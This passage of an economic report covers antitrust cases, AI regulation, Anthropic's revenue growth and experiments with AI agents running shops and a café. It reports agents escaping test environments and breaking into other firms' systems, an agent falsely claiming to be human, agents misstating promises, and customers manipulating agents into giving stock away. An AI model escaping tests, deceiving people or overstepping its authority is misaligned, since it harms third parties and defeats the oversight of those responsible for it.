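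The prices also show that skilled people were still scarce at companies whose products are meant to replace skilled work. A firm that could copy its best researcher would have little reason to pay billions of dollars for a small team. It might still buy companies for their customers, data or secret methods.

### Cursor and Hugging Face

Cursor, an AI coding assistant from a startup founded in 2022, reached annualized revenue of $3 billion by the end of April 2026, up from $2 billion in February. It relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold competing coding tools. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* suggests that competition from these suppliers made selling the company more attractive.

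In April 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, got the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, as Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports. The purchase took effect on August 14, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX paid in shares, and the price was twenty times Cursor's annualized revenue in April.

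Unlike Facebook in 2012, SpaceX was behind in the market it was buying into. Cursor gained access to a very large number of AI chips to train its own models, and SpaceX gained engineers and business customers. The purchase may therefore have strengthened competition with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also suggests that a startup can grow quickly while relying on its suppliers but may need a rich owner to stop depending on them.

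Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, is closer to the older pattern. Nvidia announced the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face would still be a separate company at the end of 2026.

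Hugging Face does not compete with Nvidia's main business, but makers of rival chips need developers to find models that run well on their hardware. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked whether owning the site would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI reaches developers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will stay open to all chips and cloud services. If Nvidia broke that promise, its rivals could lose access, as Vine did when Facebook cut it off. Nvidia might then keep a larger share of its customers' chip spending, but this would not give those customers more money to spend.

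## Whether governments and the public can hold a dominant firm back

The Justice Department's questions to Nvidia are the first stage of a process that usually takes years in the United States. The table lists the Microsoft case, which set the legal pattern, and four later cases against Google, Meta and Amazon.

| Case and year filed | Charge | Ruling | Remedy | Time since filing | Status in December 2026 |
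|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1998 | Illegally protecting the Windows monopoly | Liable, partly upheld in 2001 | Limits on contracts, access to technical information | 4.5 years to an approved settlement | Over; the terms expired in 2011 |
| Google search, 2020 | Paying to be the default search engine | Liable, 2024 | No exclusive contracts, some data for rivals | 6 years | On appeal |
| Meta, 2020 | Buying Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competition | Not liable, 2025 | None | 6 years | On appeal |
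| Google ad technology, 2023 | Tying its ad exchange to its software for publishers | Liable, 2025 | An end to the tie, access for rivals | Almost 4 years | Google plans to appeal |
| Amazon, 2023 | Keeping prices high across online retail | None yet | None yet | 3 years | Trial due in March 2027 |

### The American cases

The Justice Department and 20 states argued that Microsoft had used contracts and software design to keep Netscape's web browser off new computers, because programs that ran in a browser might one day make Windows unnecessary. A judge agreed and in June 2000 ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the core of the ruling but threw out the breakup. The settlement that followed barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing rival software, but by then Netscape had lost almost all of its users.

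In 2021, Google paid Apple and others $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default on their products. Judge Amit Mehta found such deals illegal, but in September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI assistants had begun to compete with search. He instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data and results with rivals. Nearly a year after his final orders, he was worried that the preparations were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The orders still allow Google to pay to be the default. State officials have asked the appeals court to ban these payments, arguing that Google could otherwise use the gains from its past anticompetitive conduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

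In the ad technology case, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its exchange, where websites auction their ad space. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she relied on the Microsoft ruling of 2001, which requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court breaks a company up. That ruling was the government's first big victory over a software company, but it made later breakups harder. Brinkema instead ordered Google to open the exchange to rival software for six years. The government had asked for 15, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

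The government's expert estimated that one of these changes would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, so a website that sold $100 of ads would keep $3.40 more. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the two Google rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. Constantin (2026) notes in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that European officials had also concluded that only a sale would work.

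Meta won its antitrust case because the market had changed while the government waited. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued eight years later. When Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, people were using TikTok and YouTube for much the same purposes as Meta's apps, and he found that Meta had no monopoly. The appeals court will hear this case and the Google search case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

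Amazon has yet to face trial. In its first suit, the FTC argues that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, which keeps prices up everywhere. A judge refused in October to postpone the trial (Koenig (2026), *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). By mid-September the FTC and 22 states had brought a second suit, alleging that Amazon secretly manipulated its ad auctions and took more than $20 billion from about 1.2 million advertisers over six years, or roughly $17,000 each (Mon (2026), *How FTC's $20B Amazon Suit May Shake Up Ad Enforcement*). Sellers say that Amazon's fees and policies have worsened since the first suit (Knox (2026), *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing*).

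### Europe's rules and fines

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has applied in full since March 2024, was meant to avoid the delay of proving a monopoly in each case. It lists in advance what the largest platforms may not do. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act in April 2025. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favoring its own services in search results and restricting app developers in its Play Store, according to *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026).

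The table compares some of the best-known fines with each company's profit in the same year. It uses 2025 profit for Google's 2026 fine, and profit for the year to March 2021 for Alibaba's.

| Fine | Amount | Share of a year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, EU, Android contracts, 2018 | $5.1 billion | 16% |
| Facebook, FTC, privacy, 2019 | $5 billion | 27% |
| Alibaba, China, 2021 | $2.8 billion | 12% |
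| Google, EU, ad technology, 2025 | $3.5 billion | 3% |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | $0.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Google, Digital Markets Act, 2026 | about $1 billion | 0.8% |

Google makes enough profit to cover its 2026 fine in about three days. Facebook's share price rose on the day news broke of its fine, the largest in the table relative to profit. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Google would be $40 billion, or 30 percent of its 2025 profit. The Commission has never imposed a fine near that limit. It also has to consider Washington, which was threatening new tariffs when the Commission fined Google in July, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

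Orders to share data could slow a platform more than fines. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Android features to competing AI assistants and to give rival services, including AI services that search the web, detailed data on what people search for and click. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed and asked for interim relief. Google can easily afford a fine, but this order would give rivals some of the data that has kept its search results ahead.

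### China's action against Alibaba and Ant

Chinese officials stopped a platform's growth within months. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange halted the listing the next day. In December the market regulator began investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan. Regulators also made Ant reorganize under banking rules, and Ma gave up control of it in January 2023.

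Alibaba's revenue grew by 41 percent in the year to March 2021, 19 percent the next year and 2 percent the year after. Lockdowns and weak consumer spending explain some of the slowdown. But Pinduoduo, a rival shopping platform in the same economy, grew by 58 percent in 2021 and 39 percent in 2022. Pinduoduo probably benefited because merchants could now sell on both sites.

A state that can act this quickly also harms companies it would like to keep. The fine was one of Alibaba's smaller costs. The campaign soon spread to ride-hailing, video games and private tutoring, so investors and managers did not know what officials would forbid next. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and in 2022 the government began to relax its campaign as the economy weakened.

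### Growth before and after

The next table compares average yearly revenue growth before and after each action. Microsoft's and Alibaba's figures are for fiscal years, and the Digital Markets Act figures are for Google.

| Action | Growth before | Growth after | Did it slow the firm? | Did it help rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1998 | 32% (1993 to 1998) | 16% (1998 to 2003) | Perhaps somewhat | Probably |
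| Google search, 2020 | 19% (2015 to 2020) | 17% (2020 to 2025) | No | Not yet |
| Meta, 2020 | 37% (2015 to 2020) | 19% (2020 to 2025) | No | No |
| Google ad technology, 2023 | 24% (2020 to 2022) | 13% (2022 to 2025) | No | Not yet |
| Amazon, 2023 | 11% (2021 to 2023) | 12% (2023 to 2025) | No | Not yet |
| Digital Markets Act, 2024 | 9% (2021 to 2023) | 14% (2023 to 2025) | No | Too early to tell |
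| Alibaba and Ant, 2020 | 42% (2018 to 2021) | 9% (2021 to 2024) | Yes | Yes |

Several firms grew more slowly after being sued, but for other reasons. Meta never had to change anything, so the suit can't be why its growth halved. Google grew unusually fast in 2021, when the pandemic moved shopping and advertising online, so its growth after the ad technology suit looks slow by comparison. Its sales of ads on other companies' sites, which include the business at issue, grew only 3 percent in 2022, before the government sued.

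Microsoft's slowdown is harder to interpret because the internet bubble burst in the same years, when many offices already had computers. The antitrust case may have mattered more for what it kept Microsoft from doing. Google reached most of its early users through Microsoft's browser, and without the settlement Microsoft might have pushed those users toward its own search engine. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that Microsoft lost the market for phone software as a result. Nobody can check either claim, and Gates has an obvious reason to blame the government.

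Competition authorities have had a clearer effect on acquisitions. Britain's regulator made Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and Amazon abandoned its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in 2024 after European officials objected. Such interventions still leave a firm free to grow by improving its own products.

### What the techlash changed

The suits of 2020 and 2023 followed the techlash, the turn of public and political opinion against large technology companies from about 2017. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. Support for stricter regulation rose from 47 percent in 2020 to 56 percent in 2021, fell to 44 percent in 2022 and was 51 percent in 2024.

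Most customers stayed with Facebook after its 2018 privacy scandal. Newspapers revealed that year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, yet Facebook's revenue still grew by 37 percent. Network effects may explain why customers stayed.

The public backlash against large technology firms changed European law more than American law. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act and a law on illegal content. In the United States, California passed a privacy law in 2018, but a bill to stop platforms from favoring their own products never reached a full Senate vote. Administrations of both parties instead used existing antitrust law to sue Google, Meta and Amazon.

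Apple did more damage to Meta than any of these officials. A firm that reaches its customers through another company's product can lose them without any court case. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022, twice the FTC's fine of 2019.

### Rules and orders for AI firms

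Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Governments have begun to act earlier on AI firms than they did on the platforms. The FTC first sued Facebook over its market power 16 years after the company's founding, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, was already dealing with the EU, the FTC, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026.

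Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For Anthropic, 3 percent of the past year's revenue would be about $1 billion, and losing access to the market would cost far more. The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

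The European Commission's AI Office still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had left their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that formal investigations were possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, but a Commission official says it applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The companies could contest that reading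 in court, which would cause delays again.

American inquiries rely mostly on older consumer law. In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in every seven minutes or less at its October run rate.

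### The US government against Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contracts to ban the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused. In March 2026 the government declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude for military work.

Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a California judge ruled that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic could in theory alter its models through updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic is contesting that ruling, and contractors that rely on Claude remain at legal risk. The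 label closed off part of one market, but Anthropic's revenue still rose 2.4-fold in the quarter after the government imposed it.

A second order had a much more immediate effect. On June 12 the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, citing a technique for getting around the models' safeguards. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer worldwide because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions after more than two weeks. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes the company's complaint that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

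Anthropic switched the models off before any court had ruled. The order worked quickly because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can withdraw them at once. A government could not have recalled Windows from millions of offices this way, and it cannot recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

### Data centers and self-imposed pauses

Texas has paused grid approvals for data centers. By late 2025, companies had asked the state's grid operator to connect large new users that would draw more than 200 gigawatts in total, while the state's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of those requests were speculative, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. The pause adds to the construction delays that power shortages already cause.

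Government limits can move growth elsewhere as well as stop it. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and many companies instead built in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. An AI firm that can run its models almost anywhere has more choice of location than a steelmaker. But it still needs advanced chips, and governments can restrict the few companies that supply them. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Its revenue still grew by 65 percent that fiscal year, because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make.

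OpenAI and Anthropic also held themselves back in 2026. After agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems, both paused some of their training or testing without being ordered to by a regulator, in some cases for several weeks. But each company decided when to end its own pause, and a rival that kept training could use the time to catch up. Voluntary pauses are therefore likely to stay short unless competitors or governments join in.

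### Slow courts and fast officials

Courts may be too slow to hold back a firm that grows quickly. The table shows how much a firm would grow during legal actions of different lengths, both at Google's recent pace and at the 70 percent a year that Anthropic's projection for 2028 implies.

| Action | Length | Size at the end if growing 17% a year | Size at the end if growing 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
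| China's investigation of Alibaba | 3.5 months | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| Microsoft, from suit to approved settlement | 4.5 years | 2 times | 11 times |
| Google search, so far | 6 years | 2.6 times | 24 times |

A firm that started from Anthropic's $81 billion run rate and grew 24-fold in six years, or about 70 percent a year, would have revenue of about $1.9 trillion, less than 2 percent of today's world output. A six-year antitrust case would therefore end long before the firm had outgrown the economy, and a court can break up a company of that size. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and had it broken into 34 companies five years later. Courts would be too late only if growth stayed far above 70 percent a year. At Anthropic's pace from July to October 2026, 2.4x a year, the firm's revenue would reach about $15 trillion in six years, or 13 percent of world output.

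The greater danger of delay is that a remedy arrives after the dominant firm has won the market. Netscape had lost its users by the time Microsoft changed its contracts. If an AI firm's lead came from secret methods and a large share of the world's chips, an order to change its contracts in the sixth year might do little for rivals that no longer had customers.

The opposing argument is that AI firms need land, power, chips and licenses, and officials can withhold these without waiting for a verdict. Google needed almost nobody's permission to add a million searchers in 2004. An AI firm needs a grid connection for each new data center, an export license for some of its sales, and a regulator's approval to sell medicines or run a bank. Ant's listing and Anthropic's models show that officials can stop a firm within a day or two when they control something it cannot do without.

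It is less clear whether governments would keep such a restriction in place. The Commerce Department let Anthropic's models return within three weeks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented their approval as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. Governments that fear falling behind another country have a strong reason to let their own firms grow, and an agency that relies on a firm's models has another. China was freer to restrain Alibaba partly because online shopping has little effect on which country is more powerful. The same officials might hesitate to restrain a firm that was ahead in AI, until its growth began to threaten their own authority.

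## What AI developers and agent-run businesses have shown so far

No large company yet lets AI systems make most of its decisions. AI developers are growing very fast, with people in charge and AI systems doing much of the work. A few small shops and one café have AI managers, but they sell very little.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's yearly revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express (2026). It booked more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of that year.

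Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, the notes counted as a larger debt. The operating loss, which excludes this adjustment, was $8.06 billion in 2025, or $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, and $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 3 cents per dollar. One main cause of the third-quarter loss was $5 billion of computing that Anthropic had rented on expensive short-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

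The table gives revenue by quarter. The 2026 figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that quotes the filing. The 2025 figures are calculated from the filing's totals and yearly growth rates.

| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5 |
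| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 |

Growth slowed through 2025, jumped in early 2026 and then fell back to its late-2025 rate. Under the hyperbolic law, the growth rate would have kept rising. But the fastest growth so far came just after the slow last quarter of 2025, so one slow quarter in 2026 does not show that the surge is over.

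### OpenAI and the platforms at the same size

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it has not published accounts. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and may list by early 2027, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Until then, outsiders depend on executives' statements and press leaks.

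Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) collects reports of OpenAI's revenue and grades each one "Confident" or "Likely". By its figures, OpenAI's run rate grew at 13.8x a year between March and December 2023, then at 3.2x a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, rising from $2 billion to $13 billion. OpenAI's growth slowed sharply at a run rate of about $2 billion, while Anthropic's sped up after its run rate had reached $9 billion. OpenAI's booked revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025), and about $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports.

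The next table compares the two developers with the platforms at similar sizes, using the platforms' annual reports. Each growth figure is the next year's revenue divided by the starting year's.

| | Starting year, at $3 billion to $5 billion | Growth | Starting year, at about $30 billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2004 ($3.2 billion) | 1.9x | 2010 ($29.3 billion) | 1.3x |
| Amazon | 2002 ($3.9 billion) | 1.3x | 2010 ($34.2 billion) | 1.4x |
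| Meta | 2011 ($3.7 billion) | 1.4x | 2016 ($27.6 billion) | 1.5x |
| Nvidia | Fiscal 2008 ($4.1 billion) | 0.8x | Fiscal 2023 ($27.0 billion) | 2.3x |
| OpenAI | 2024 ($3.7 billion) | 3.5x | No published figure | |
| Anthropic | 2025 ($4.6 billion) | 7.3x in nine months | Year to September 2026 ($35.3 billion) | 2.4x at the pace of July to October |

At a few billion dollars in revenue, both AI developers grew much faster than any of the platforms had. Inflation makes the newer companies look slightly better, but its effect is far too small to explain the gap.

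At about $30 billion in revenue, Anthropic has recently grown about as fast as Nvidia did in fiscal 2024. The same surge in AI spending has increased both companies' revenue, so they are only partly independent examples of fast growth.

### The run rate month by month

Run rates show the change of pace in finer detail than quarterly accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has made "a bit of a habit" of giving its run rate in announcements. Each figure in the table below comes from the company or from press and investor reports.

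The monthly growth rate between two dates is (later run rate / earlier run rate)^(1/months) − 1. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $14 billion on February 12, a period of 1.4 months, so it grew by (14/9)^(1/1.4) − 1, or about 37 percent a month. In late May, Anthropic said its run rate had passed $47 billion "earlier this month", without giving a date, so the table uses the middle of May.

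| Date | Run rate | Monthly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion | |
| May 2025 | $3 billion | 25% |
| December 2025 | $9 billion | 17% |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | 37% |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | 55% |
| Mid-May 2026 | over $47 billion | 42% |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | 14% |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 5% |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

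Anthropic's run rate grew by an average of 45 percent a month from the end of December to mid-May, and by 10 percent a month from then to the end of October. The monthly increase in dollars also fell, from about $11 billion between February and mid-May to about $6 billion after that, although it was $10 billion in October.

Until April, the run rates seemed to follow a hyperbola. Fitting the hyperbolic law to the December, February and April figures gives e = 0.57 and a curve that becomes infinite around July 12, 2026. That curve predicts about $74 billion for mid-May, when the actual run rate had just passed $47 billion. The fit relied on three data points over three months, and it failed within six weeks.

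Loose wording can make the growth look even more extreme. InterCapital (2026) reports a statement by Amodei that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter, but booked revenue rose 2.3-fold that quarter. The 80-fold figure makes sense only as an annualized rate, since a run rate that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

### What a run rate leaves out

Anthropic's run rates agree well with its accounts. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, between the run rates for July and September. The run rate is less useful for predicting future revenue, because customers may not keep spending as they did last month.

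Most customers have not promised to keep spending. Sacra reports that 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months came from usage fees and 21 percent from subscriptions. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for another $13.8 billion of sales, about ten weeks' worth at the run rate then. According to Reuters Breakingviews, as quoted by Willison, the run rate includes four weeks of usage fees multiplied by 13, so an extra $100 million in those weeks raises it by $1.3 billion even if customers never spend that much again.

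Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers seems to be easing. Its five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue over the first nine months but 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29 percent in the first half. Large buyers can still leave quickly. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic also increasingly depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach customers, although all three sell their own AI models. Their cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

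Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue over nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Asianet Newsable raises a related question about distillation, in which other developers train their own systems on a model's answers. Sales to these developers add to Anthropic's revenue but also help competitors catch up.

Price cuts explain little of the summer slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. The company estimated that they lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent.

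### The share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic and existing owners sold $81.3 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026), more than the $75 billion of SpaceX's record offering in June. The shares opened well above the offer price of $83 and then fell from the day's high, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zcash, NEAR Lead Crypto Losses*. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share.

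In late October some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. By a rough calculation, if investors wanted annual profits equal to 5 percent of that price, Anthropic would have to earn $75 billion a year. At an after-tax profit margin of 25 percent, that requires $300 billion of revenue, almost four times the October run rate but less than Alphabet's revenue in 2025. Investors were therefore paying for another very large technology company. They could be wrong, but the price does not suggest that they expected one firm to outgrow the economy.

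### Whether AI research drives the growth

Better models clearly help Anthropic's sales, but its growth counts as self-improvement only if AI systems also speed up the research that produces those models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, supervised by people, led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the share. The company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

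The two findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 74 percent, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed of research in this way, AI systems would have to do at least half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out Claude's help on work that people lead, which would raise the speedup, and the time people spend supervising Claude, which would lower it. Cunningham and colleagues used a different method and also concluded that the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration.

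The timing does not suggest that AI-led research caused the surge in sales either. In February, when Claude led almost none of the research, the run rate was growing by roughly half every month. In August and September, when Claude led about a quarter of it, the run rate grew by 5 percent a month. Research takes months to reach customers, so work that Claude led in August might not affect revenue until 2027. But the surge of early 2026 came too soon for Claude-led research to have contributed much. More customers, more delegated work and the outside money that paid for computers in advance explain the surge better.

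Anthropic is also using AI in chip design, where each cycle takes much longer. Sacra, citing The Information, says a 15-person team designing Anthropic's own chips uses Claude for engineering and design. The report does not quantify the time saved, and any new chip would still have to wait for factory capacity.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

Anthropic's researchers and managers are still people, but Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of whole businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon's founders expect other people to build such businesses and want to study the failures first. They do not plan to build a chain of AI-run shops themselves.

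| Trial | Model in charge | Work left to people | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, phase one (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocking, and acting as the wholesaler | Lost money |
| Office shop, phase two (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Deliveries, purchases and rescuing bad decisions | Loss-making weeks largely gone |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (2026) | Claude | Shop work, legal employment, advice | Down $62,000 after four months |
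| Andon Café, Stockholm (2026) | Google's Gemini | Making and serving coffee | Still unprofitable in November |

In the first trial, Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI agent named Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging service. It found unusual products quickly but was bad at making money. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which staff had started ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts but resumed them within days. For a time, Claudius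 also claimed to be a person and said it would make deliveries in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most useful changes. Most weeks were profitable, and the business expanded to New York and London.

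Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic blames this on both agents running on the same model and having many of the same blind spots. Once, both were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958, until a human employee told them it was illegal. This is a small real example of the shared mistakes that weaken Patel's plan to replace managers with copies.

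Customers who tried to cheat the agents often succeeded. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running their vending machine to give away all its stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts just over $14,000 of sales across seven vending machines and no meaningful profit for any agent, although people intervened regularly.

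### A shop and a café

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its AI agent, Luna, had $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the products, found painters, and interviewed and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, reports that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and had a human "Board" to turn to when it got stuck. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

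After four months the shop was down $62,000, about $30,000 of it from rent, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the *New York Times*. Luna, the AI agent running the shop, approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop without staff and it had to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It posted one worker's salary where the others could read it, and promised another an advance through a payment account it did not have. When an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna first suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance from Andon, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.

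The café in Stockholm began better. Its agent, Mona, dealt with the permits, hired two baristas and made over $4,000 in fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Of this, $1,269 came from two one-off deals, in which one customer paid for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid to have a pastry named after it.

By May the café had taken in more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its $21,000 budget remained (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, and some on 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. Willison quotes the egg purchase from Andon's own account. Andon says the agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view and loses track of what it has already ordered (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

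Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still losing money in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. If the average purchase were $8, ten of them would bring in $80, which would not pay one barista for a day, let alone two. A better manager might have attracted more customers, but at that level of sales the café could not have made a profit even with a free manager.

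### What a small shop can test

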